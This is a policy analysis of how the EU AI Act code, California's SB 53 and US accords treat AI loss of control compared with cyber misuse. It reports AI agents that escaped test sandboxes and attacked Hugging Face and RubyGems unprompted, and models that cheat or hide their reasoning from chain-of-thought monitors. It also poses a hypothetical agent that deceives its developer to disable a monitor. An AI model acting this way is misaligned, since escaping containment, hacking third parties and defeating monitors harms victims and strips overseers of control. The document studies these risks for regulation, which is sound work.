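### Whether the omission understates the harm

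Critics can fairly say that safety frameworks give a misleading picture of AI's dangers if they cover remote catastrophes but omit economic displacement, a harm the companies' own leaders expect. One way to test this criticism is to examine OpenAI's rules for choosing which risks to track.

Job loss could meet OpenAI's severity threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Knowledge workers make up about 62% of the US workforce. If they earn the same share of $20 trillion in labour income, a 10% pay cut would cost them about $1.2 trillion a year. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, other people would gain more than that, so the country as a whole would not lose. The other risks in OpenAI's framework don't come with gains that could pay for the damage.

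Job loss fits OpenAI's other conditions less well. OpenAI would have to measure the danger in a model before release, and nobody has a reliable way to do that for job loss. The harm must also be immediate or irreversible. Displacement usually builds up over years, which gives governments time to respond, although it could become irreversible in the way Kulveit and colleagues describe. Leaving job loss out is therefore consistent with OpenAI's rules and doesn't imply that the company thinks it unlikely.

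Developers reply that governments must provide the remedy, and Anthropic calls governments the only actors able to "comprehensively support workers through economic transition". This is clearly correct for income support, since no AI company could run a national unemployment scheme. Few people would want an AI company to decide which occupations survive, either.

The case for leaving economic displacement out of safety frameworks is weaker when it comes to disclosure. Developers, unlike governments, can see which kinds of work their customers have handed over entirely to a model. Anthropic already supports requiring AI companies, including itself, to report effects on the workforce. Any developer could commit to such reporting in its safety framework now. For instance, it could forecast which tasks each new model will take over, publish the forecast with the model, and check it a year later.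 That would need no threshold and would not delay a release. But companies that sell automation have an interest in keeping the figures vague, so government statisticians would need access to the underlying data.

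## What laws and governments require

Lawmakers have so far proposed little more than reporting requirements on job loss. They have gone further on cyberattacks and loss of control, which the European Union and California both name in rules that regulators can enforce. Stix and colleagues count these rules among the few legal frameworks with duties on loss of control, along with the proposed federal AI Risk Evaluation Act. How much a developer must do about each risk depends on the rules' definitions and deadlines, and on how early in a model's life they apply.

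### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce "systemic risks", but leaves the method largely open. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still obey the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed. Following the code is not conclusive proof of obeying the Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*.

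Signatories to the code must assess four risks: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI took its definitions of loss of control and cyber offence almost word for word from the code. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, and the code's examples include threats to economic security. Mass unemployment could in principle qualify, but each company decides whether it does.

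For each of the four risks, the company writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, tests the model, and estimates the harm's likelihood and severity. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate". The company compares the result with risk tiers it has already defined, leaving a safety margin for weak tests and for safeguards that might fail. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must reduce it before it continues developing, selling or using the model. It must also explain its decision in a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.

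These duties are formally the same for cyber offence and loss of control, but they are easier to carry out for cyber offence. The code requires "measurable" tiers defined by a model's capabilities and makes propensities optional, but loss of control depends on both.

The code lets companies use other criteria for some risks, but not for the four on its list. OpenAI calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory. That label reflects the state of the science but is hard to reconcile with the code.

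The testing rules are similarly uneven. For cyber offence, testers must draw out at least as much of a model's capability as a realistic attacker could, which gives them a standard to aim for. For loss of control, the more relevant rule is that they must minimise the risk of the model deceiving them, for example by deliberately doing badly, but no test can yet confirm that they have succeeded.

Companies must normally bring in independent evaluators too. They can go without if they search early, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and still find nobody qualified. That exception probably matters more for loss of control, since companies can draw on a large security industry for cyber tests.

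One part of the code addresses loss of control directly. Its definition of insider threats includes AI models as well as spies and disgruntled employees. Signatories must reduce the risk that a model copies its own weights (the numbers that determine how it works) out of secure storage. The suggested safeguards include virtual machines, but OpenAI's ExploitGym agents ran on isolated virtual machines and still attacked Hugging Face, without needing to copy their own weights.

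### Deadlines after an incident

Under the code, the deadline for an initial report to the AI Office depends on the harm:

| Harm to which the model contributed | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

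The deadline runs from when the company learns of its model's involvement. A final report with a root cause analysis is due within 60 days of resolving the incident.

Loss of control has no specific reporting deadline. If an agent switches off its monitor and then quietly finishes its work, the company must report this within days only if it counts as a serious cybersecurity breach. It might count as a "near miss", which can oblige the company to update its report on the model within a reasonable time.

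The five-day deadline would apply to the Hugging Face attack because it was a cybersecurity breach. OpenAI discovered its models' involvement on July 20, 2026, so a report would have been due by July 25. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) write in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI informed the AI Office. They argue that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Reports under the code go to regulators, so this is consistent with Booth's point that no law required OpenAI to disclose the attack publicly.

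OpenAI had not reported an earlier incident, in May, when its models got out of a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public software library. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission has acknowledged this and that the AI Act required a report. The case shows a basic weakness of incident reporting. If a company doesn't report what happens inside its systems, a regulator may have no other way to find out in time.

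### What the Commission can enforce

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale in the EU, and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine for a company with annual revenue of $20 billion would be $600 million. However, the EU's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when these powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

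The first big test is about models that attacked without being told to. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents about their incidents, but the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. In its first requests to leading developers, the Commission asked, among other things, whether their models run in environments the models cannot break out of.

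On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission could open formal investigations that month or in January. In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the Commission had so far only requested information and was still assessing the replies. It had not yet decided whether either company broke the law.

### Models that never reach the market

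The hardest legal question is whether the AI Act covers these incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised this question in October, and lawyers cited by Constantin think the Act's research exemption covers the tests. Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI intended ExploitGym to be a closed test, and most of the attacking agents ran on a model it never planned to release.

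The Commission interprets the duties more broadly. It told Soares that they cover a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) also argues that models never released to the public may fall under the Act.

Recital 97 of the Act gives this view some support. It excludes models used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights. But under the same recital, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties by themselves, so the question remains open.

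The Commission has a stronger legal basis in OpenAI's case because some of the attackers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. The code's definition of a model generally includes versions with few or no safeguards, so OpenAI can't easily treat the test version of Sol as a separate product. The Commission could argue that OpenAI had failed to assess the risks of a model it was already selling. If only the unreleased model had attacked, the Commission would have to rely much more on its broad reading of the Act.

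Even if the Act applies, its remedies are poorly suited to unreleased models. Ordering a company to withdraw a model from sale has no effect if the model was never on sale. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that companies can also say they have shut down the model and switched to another. OpenAI had stopped using its research model by July 25, before the Commission's powers took effect. A fine would still be possible, and Pandit suggests that regulators could specify safeguards such as limits on internet access.

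This gap matters much more for loss of control than for cyber misuse. A law that applies only once a product is released covers most misuse by outsiders, but misses the earlier period when a misaligned model can already do harm inside the company.

Victims may have other legal options, but these raise a similar problem. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, pointed out to Soares that under the EU's Product Liability Directive a manufacturer can argue that a product left the manufacturer's control against its will. If courts accepted that defence too readily, a developer could cite its loss of control to avoid paying for the damage. Gori asks whether regulators should instead look at what the developer did to prevent the loss of control.

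### California's SB 53

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to explain in their safety frameworks how they manage catastrophic risk from models they use internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send summaries of their risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose.

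A catastrophic risk, under the statute, is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- **Clause A:** gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- **Clause B:** carries out a cyberattack, or acts in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".
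- **Clause C:** evades the control of its developer or user.

A cyberattack that nobody ordered falls under clause B. If the model also escaped its developer's control, as in the Hugging Face attack, clause C applies as well.

On its plain wording, SB 53's definition covers loss of control better than it covers ordinary cyber misuse. When a hacker directs a model through an attack step by step, a human is supervising it, so clause B doesn't seem to apply. Clause C doesn't apply either if the model is obeying its user. The legislature mentioned AI-enabled hacking in its opening findings, but the definition seems to cover hacking only when the model works largely alone, such as when a criminal gives a group of agents a target and leaves them unsupervised. A court could read the definition more broadly and decide that a criminal's supervision isn't "meaningful" oversight.

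The high damage threshold limits this advantage. The Hugging Face attack fits clauses B and C, but nothing the companies disclosed suggests damage near $1 billion. A developer still has to consider whether a similar attack could foreseeably cause that much harm, because the definition covers future risk as well as past damage.

The reporting rules are narrower. Under the statute, loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and deception of the developer only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Anthropic's June 2026 testing proposal copies these limits. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

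It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack under SB 53. Nobody was hurt, so any duty to report would depend on the law's deception clause. That clause has an exception for tests designed to provoke deception, but ExploitGym tested hacking, so the exception probably would not apply. OpenAI could still argue that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, not the company. The EU's five-day rule for cyberattacks does not depend on whom the agents meant to deceive.

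Californians will see little of what companies report to the state. Incident reports and summaries of internal risks are exempt from the state's public records law, and the emergency office will publish only anonymous, combined information about incidents, starting in 2027. Developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a model, so they may never publish one for a research model kept inside the company.

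SB 53 partly makes up for this by protecting staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The company may not retaliate against them for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the state's attorney general. These protections are particularly useful for loss of control inside a company, because employees may be the only people who can see the evidence.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue to collect it. A large frontier developer has annual revenue of more than $500 million, so one violation would cost it less than 0.2% of that. The penalty also applies to a company that breaks its own framework, so the attorney general could enforce a specific promise about loss of control more easily than a vague one.

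New York's RAISE Act is broadly similar. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office announced that developers would have 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it had occurred. The shorter deadline matters, but a company can take a long time to determine that an incident has occurred, as OpenAI did. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law also creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator.

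### Voluntary rules in Washington

The federal government has relied more on agreements and informal pressure. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. But the same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1. The article calls the result a licensing system in practice.

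A government that can hold back a model in this way can act on a risk without first naming it in a law. But companies then have no clear duty to meet, and outsiders can't judge how the government treats each risk. The Information reported in early November, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), that the administration would not release details of the framework, so the public can't check whether federal testers look for loss of control. Access shortly before release would also come too late to prevent a model from escaping during training.

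Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to four layers of checks in the White House accord of September 29, 2026. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an outside auditor, and make a committee of independent directors responsible for overseeing the work.

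Mascellino lists the risks as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The list does not name loss of control, but the accord covers part of that risk by asking companies to monitor alignment and to stop models from hacking systems "in unintended ways". This addresses the Hugging Face attack more directly than anything in SB 53's reporting rules. If an agent resisted shutdown without hacking anything, the accord would cover it only under the broad heading of alignment.

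The accord has little force. President Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formal self-regulation. *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (TechSpot, 2026) found no penalty for breaking it and reported that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start". SB 53 could add some force indirectly, since a company that falsely claimed to have these controls might be making a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

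### A proposed ban and an international compact

A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 would go much further. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) argues that the bill would cover systems already in use. In November, Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, but neither ban is law.

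A ban on superintelligent models would spare regulators from deciding whether a developer could control one. They would still have to decide which models had the forbidden traits, and would face the same difficulties with testing. A ban on recursive self-improvement would have a similar problem, because AI already helps developers with research and lawmakers would have to decide how much help is too much.

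The UK has chosen human control as the starting point for an international AI agreement. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham indicated international principles should come before a British AI bill. The plan gives loss of control more prominence than most existing rules do, but for now it creates no duties for developers.

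### Equal mention, unequal duties

Three hypothetical incidents show how differently the EU code and SB 53 treat the two risks. The answers for the EU code apply if the code covers the model.

| Incident | EU code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| A hacker closely directs a model in an attack that closes a port for a week | Report within 5 days, or 2 if the disruption is irreversible | Probably not reportable, even if the damage exceeds $1 billion |
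| An agent breaks into another company unprompted and does modest damage | Report within 5 days | Reportable only if the deception clause applies |
| An agent deceives its developer to disable a monitor, but harms nobody | No fixed deadline, unless it is a serious cybersecurity breach | Report within 15 days if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |

The EU code treats loss of control and cyber misuse equally until an incident occurs. Its reporting deadlines depend on the harm caused, so developers must report a cyberattack quickly but may have longer to report a serious loss of control. SB 53 puts more weight on whether a human was in charge, but its high thresholds exclude many small failures that could warn of a larger one.

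The Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic concern agents that escaped their tests, so enforcement does not simply prioritise cyber misuse over loss of control. But those agents also broke into other organisations' systems, which gave regulators victims and a breach to investigate. It is much less certain that the Commission would have acted if the agents had evaded their developers' controls without hacking anyone.

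Lawmakers could correct part of this imbalance by requiring developers to report whenever a model gets past their containment or monitoring outside a test designed to provoke that behavior, even if no one is harmed. SB 53's deception clause covers some of these incidents, but it leaves out evasion without deception and applies only if the developer judges that the incident shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Dropping the risk condition would produce more reports of trivial failures, but it would also let regulators see the small incidents that researchers need to study how control fails.

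## Whether loss of control deserves equal priority

The EU code and California's SB 53 both name loss of control and cyber misuse, but treat them differently after an incident. People who argue over whether the two risks deserve equal priority often mean different things by "equal priority".

### Four kinds of equality

Equal mention means listing loss of control wherever a document lists cyber misuse. Most large developers already do this. It takes almost no effort and, on its own, changes very little.

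Equal spending means comparable money, staff and computing power. A company could employ ten people to test for jailbreaks and ten to study deception, but the second problem might need 100 people, or might not be solvable with any number.

Equal legal force means comparable duties, deadlines and fines. The EU code does not meet this standard because it sets a deadline for reporting a serious cyberattack but no specific deadline for reporting an agent that disables its monitor.

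Loss of control and cyber misuse have equal power to halt a model if a bad finding about one can stop training or block a release as readily as a bad finding about the other. Amodei's June proposal would treat the two risks alike in this respect. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does so only partly because it has no Critical threshold for long-range autonomy or for a model's ability to copy itself.

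The power to halt a model also depends on who bears the burden of proof. Suppose a regulator may stop a model only after showing that it is dangerous. A working exploit is enough to show this for cyber misuse, but tests for loss of control may be inconclusive, in which case the model goes ahead. If the developer must instead show that people can stay in control, the regulator can stop the model when the same tests are inconclusive. Two laws that name the same risks could therefore have opposite effects.

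### Severity and lead time

The case for giving loss of control equal or higher priority usually starts from the worst outcomes. A cyberattack that shut hospitals across a country would kill people, and mass unemployment would hurt many more, but the government and the public would still be able to respond. Loss of control in its strict form would take that ability away, so people may not get a second attempt at keeping control, whereas they can learn from a bad cyberattack and prepare better for the next one.

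This argument is good for permanent loss of control but poor for the other incidents called loss of control. People can repair the damage when a coding agent wipes a database, so treating it as urgently as extinction would waste effort.

A second reason is lead time. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. His main evidence is the decline of chain-of-thought monitoring, OpenAI's most important monitoring tool. The company has tried not to train on a model's chain of thought, so the model has no direct incentive to hide anything there. That protection is weakening because models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AI systems, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at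 manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing it down.

When OpenAI found that Astra was dangerously good at hacking, it could restrict access within weeks. No one has a similarly quick fix for a monitor that no longer works. Pachocki thinks there is no satisfactory theory of how models carry what they learn into new situations, and that one is unlikely soon without help from more powerful AI. If a fix takes years of research, that research has to start before the danger is obvious.

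Safety research can also start too early to be of much use. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because studying the alignment of those models would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. He thinks today's models are similar enough to the dangerous ones that an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk. Although this argument conveniently excuses companies, including his own, for not slowing down earlier, similarity to dangerous models is a reasonable test of when safety research is useful. Agents that plan, cheat and recruit one another clearly meet it.

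### Warnings from inside the companies

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon said he was leaving Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI, where he had worked previously, of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He also said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and was not clearly on track to have one.

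Hubinger's remark about the missing plan deserves more weight than his percentage. He runs the relevant team, so he is well placed to know whether it has a plan. Nobody has observed anything like human extinction by AI, so there is no record to check a figure of 10% against. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports odds of 10%, 20% and sometimes far more for an AI catastrophe. People who fear AI are also more likely to take jobs in AI safety, which probably raises safety teams' estimates. Hubinger's figure also isn't strictly an estimate of loss of control, since AI could kill people by helping a terrorist make a pathogen.

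Critics reply that frightening predictions are good for business. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, argues that technology leaders promote a story in which superintelligence is inevitable and only they can make it safe. This theory fits Coxon poorly. He told Axios that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested and had nothing to gain from raising the company's value (Axios' *Scoop*, 2026).

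The sincerity of the companies themselves is harder to establish. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out that technology firms have a long history of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. That same week, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane (2026), wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company supported independent audits in Massachusetts. The two accounts may describe different versions of the proposal, or OpenAI may have changed its position. In either case, OpenAI's lobbying is a better guide to its priorities than its executives' stated fears.

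A developer's warning can be self-interested and still be true, so it makes sense to give more weight to evidence that developers did not produce, such as Hugging Face's own records of the July attack.

### Plans to slow development

Calls for a slowdown became more specific in 2026. In June, OpenAI proposed an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary, following a similar statement from Anthropic (Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*). In July, employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", urging Washington to back an international framework that could slow development. The petition had more than 1,200 signatures, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

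Amodei's September plan has three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer gives a team of outsiders the kind of continuing access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices, examine its training and report incidents. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
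- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Evaluators would make any later promise to slow down easier to check, but they do not slow development themselves. The other two steps depend on rivals and governments.

Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and an overall pace for frontier development. Amodei still calls a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic had already begun working with embedded evaluators.

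OpenAI's latest proposal goes further in principle. On November 30, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that developers agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they cite keeping people in control as a reason both to continue building AI and to limit it.

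To measure capability, OpenAI suggests perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in a test text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in four scores 4, and one that gives each a probability of one in two scores 2. Lower scores are better. Companies could compare their scores only if they used the same text and split it into tokens the same way.

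Perplexity is a useful general measure because it doesn't depend on a handful of tasks that models will soon master. But it doesn't measure a model's propensities or its access. Two models could have equal scores even if later training had taught one to cheat, or if only one could edit its own monitoring software. OpenAI partly allows for this by proposing to tie the first limit to how well people can still oversee a model's behaviour.

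*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. If governments filled those gaps, loss of control would have higher priority than the other risks, because the pace of all frontier development would depend on confidence in human control.

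### Vague scenarios and distant machines

Sauvik Das, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Carnegie Mellon University, told ABC News that media hype about existential risk is out of proportion to the risk's likelihood. Other sceptics quoted by ABC News said the warnings are usually vague hypotheticals. This objection has some support from people who take the risk seriously, since most of the scenarios in Apollo Research's playbook were too vague for the researchers to estimate a cost.

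Some recent scenarios are specific enough to answer the complaint about vagueness. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, describes agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks without an owner. Testers can check each of those abilities separately. Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology gave ABC News a simpler example, in which vague instructions lead a swarm of agents to attack hospitals instead of Hugging Face. Neither scenario shows how likely a catastrophe is, since an agent that can rent a server may still not last long once people start looking for it.

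The writer Cal Newport makes a more basic objection in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026). He writes that nobody knows how to build superintelligent machines, that they may be impossible, and that making language models bigger will not be nearly enough. He regards recursive self-improvement as an old story that lets people discuss science fiction without dealing with the technical obstacles.

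Two days before he wrote this, OpenAI announced that one of its unreleased models had produced a proof for one of mathematics' seven Millennium Prize problems. That makes confident claims about the limits of language models look risky, though proving theorems is very different from escaping human control. Pachocki gives a better answer, arguing that AI need only exceed people at enough things, not everything, to be dangerous. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were not superintelligent, and more capable versions could do great harm without being superintelligent either.

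Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, distinguishes claims about where AI is heading from claims about how fast and how far it will go. This distinction is helpful here because someone who expects AI to take on more research and independent work, but over 20 years instead of three, has good reason to fund work on control and much less reason to halt training now.

### AI as a normal technology

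The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer the most developed alternative. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform society without becoming a separate species that people have to contain. They think its economic effects arrive slowly because companies must build products, reorganise work and deal with regulation.

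Kapoor and Narayanan make a different argument about safety. In May 2026, they wrote in their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, that attackers do not have to wait for organisations that are slow to adopt AI. Protection against misuse therefore depends on resilience (better defences throughout society), which they prefer to nonproliferation (keeping dangerous capabilities out of most people's hands). Nuclear nonproliferation was costly but somewhat enforceable, because bombs need enriched uranium. AI has no such bottleneck, and they think rival states can match the leading models within months.

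Kapoor and Narayanan also describe three features that make a government intervention extraordinary: it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features an intervention has, the stronger the justification it needs.

This standard is persuasive for cyber misuse, where banning a model's release punishes its maker and its honest users for what a criminal might do. It is less persuasive for loss of control. If a company's own agents break out of a test, the company is directly responsible, so restricting it does not burden an innocent party. Slow adoption also offers little protection, because the dangerous use can begin inside the developer before anyone else has the model. The Hugging Face attack happened this way, about two months after Kapoor and Narayanan published their argument.

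Their point about bottlenecks is still a reason not to rely on a halt by one developer. If others can build an equally capable model a few months later, the halt gains the world only those months, and it is worthwhile only if somebody uses them well.

oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, rejects their view that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs, but thinks their policies may be right anyway, because weaker defences would be especially dangerous if AI is not normal. The two sides have found common ground before. Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, wrote with forecasters who expect a rapid takeoff in AI, and found that their near-term policy priorities largely converged.

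### Competition with China

American officials object mostly to the power to halt. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said in September that the United States could not pause because China would not, and that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters". *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) reports that President Trump told the United Nations later that month that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins.

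Amodei accepts much of this and says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He replies that companies can slow down without stopping, while the United States keeps its export controls and seeks agreements with China. A more demanding plan, covered in Axios' *First look* (2026), is a verified slowdown by the United States and China, in which companies in several countries would approach superintelligence over many years, perhaps a decade.

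Bessent's objection assumes that the winner of the race controls what it has built. If it does not, finishing first brings no security, and both countries have a reason to avoid that outcome. Verifying each other's restraint is a separate and harder problem. Training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, and a country that suspects cheating has a strong incentive to cheat too.

Competition is a much weaker argument against the other forms of equal priority. American companies could report every escape from a test environment and spend more on monitoring without giving China a large advantage.

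### Whether warnings distract from present harms

Critics often argue that talk of catastrophe distracts from harms people already suffer, such as fraud, biased decisions and lost jobs. Sinha complains that safety concerns "completely hijacked" debate about AI in September 2026, and that the language of superintelligence misdirects public concern and derails policy.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi then measured how worried they were about different risks.

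The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. In all conditions, people were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe. Greater worry about one risk does not seem to reduce worry about another.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments measured how members of the public felt shortly after reading headlines. The results considerably weaken the claim about public opinion but provide little evidence about institutional budgets. A legislative committee can hold only a limited number of hearings, and a regulator with a small staff can run only a few investigations at once. Warnings of extinction could therefore crowd out their work on fraud or wages even if voters remain just as worried about those problems.

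### What experts, forecasters and the public think

The largest survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Katja Grace and colleagues, 2024), gives some support to both sides. It questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading conferences. Their median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was 5%. 86% said that AI spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 71% said the same about AI worsening inequality.

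When the researchers asked some participants specifically about extinction or disempowerment caused by an inability to control AI, the median estimate doubled to 10%. That is only one way the broader outcome could happen, so it can't be more likely than the broader outcome, and many respondents were probably guessing.

Professional forecasters gave lower figures. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, AI experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while superforecasters, who have strong records on shorter-term questions, put it at 0.38%. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap. Both groups have poor records of forecasting AI progress. The institute later reported that superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6%. AI did reach that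 standard by then. This is a reason not to treat the lower extinction figure as the expert one, though underestimating progress doesn't prove that they underestimated the danger.

Public polls in the United States put jobs and misuse near the top:

- TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* reported in August 2026 that job replacement remained the main fear.
- Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, found that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year.
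- A Chapman University survey found that Americans fear what AI might do to politics or the economy more than they fear cyberterrorism, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026).
- Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a possible threat to human survival. Brian O'Neill, a dean at the university, said people were nonetheless "much more worried" about humans using AI to harm others.

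These polls asked different questions, so their results can't form a single ranking. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) shows how much the choice of answer options matters. When a Pew Research Center survey offered a middle option, 37% chose it, 52% were more concerned than excited, and 9% were more excited than concerned.

People who worry most about jobs may still want rules about control. In an October AP-NORC poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast and about eight in ten wanted it kept under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it, which is close to Amodei's position. Views also differ by party. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026),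 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

Polls are good evidence of what voters would support, but they provide no evidence of how likely an AI system is to escape control, because respondents have no better way of knowing that than researchers do.

### The arithmetic and its limits

Suppose that cyberattacks using AI will certainly cost the world $100 billion a year. Suppose also that loss of control has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $100 trillion loss, roughly a year of the world's economic output. The expected yearly cost of loss of control is 0.001 × $100 trillion, which is also $100 billion. On this measure the two risks deserve equal concern, even though loss of control will most likely cost nothing in any given year. Over 30 years, the chance of at least one such loss is about 3%.

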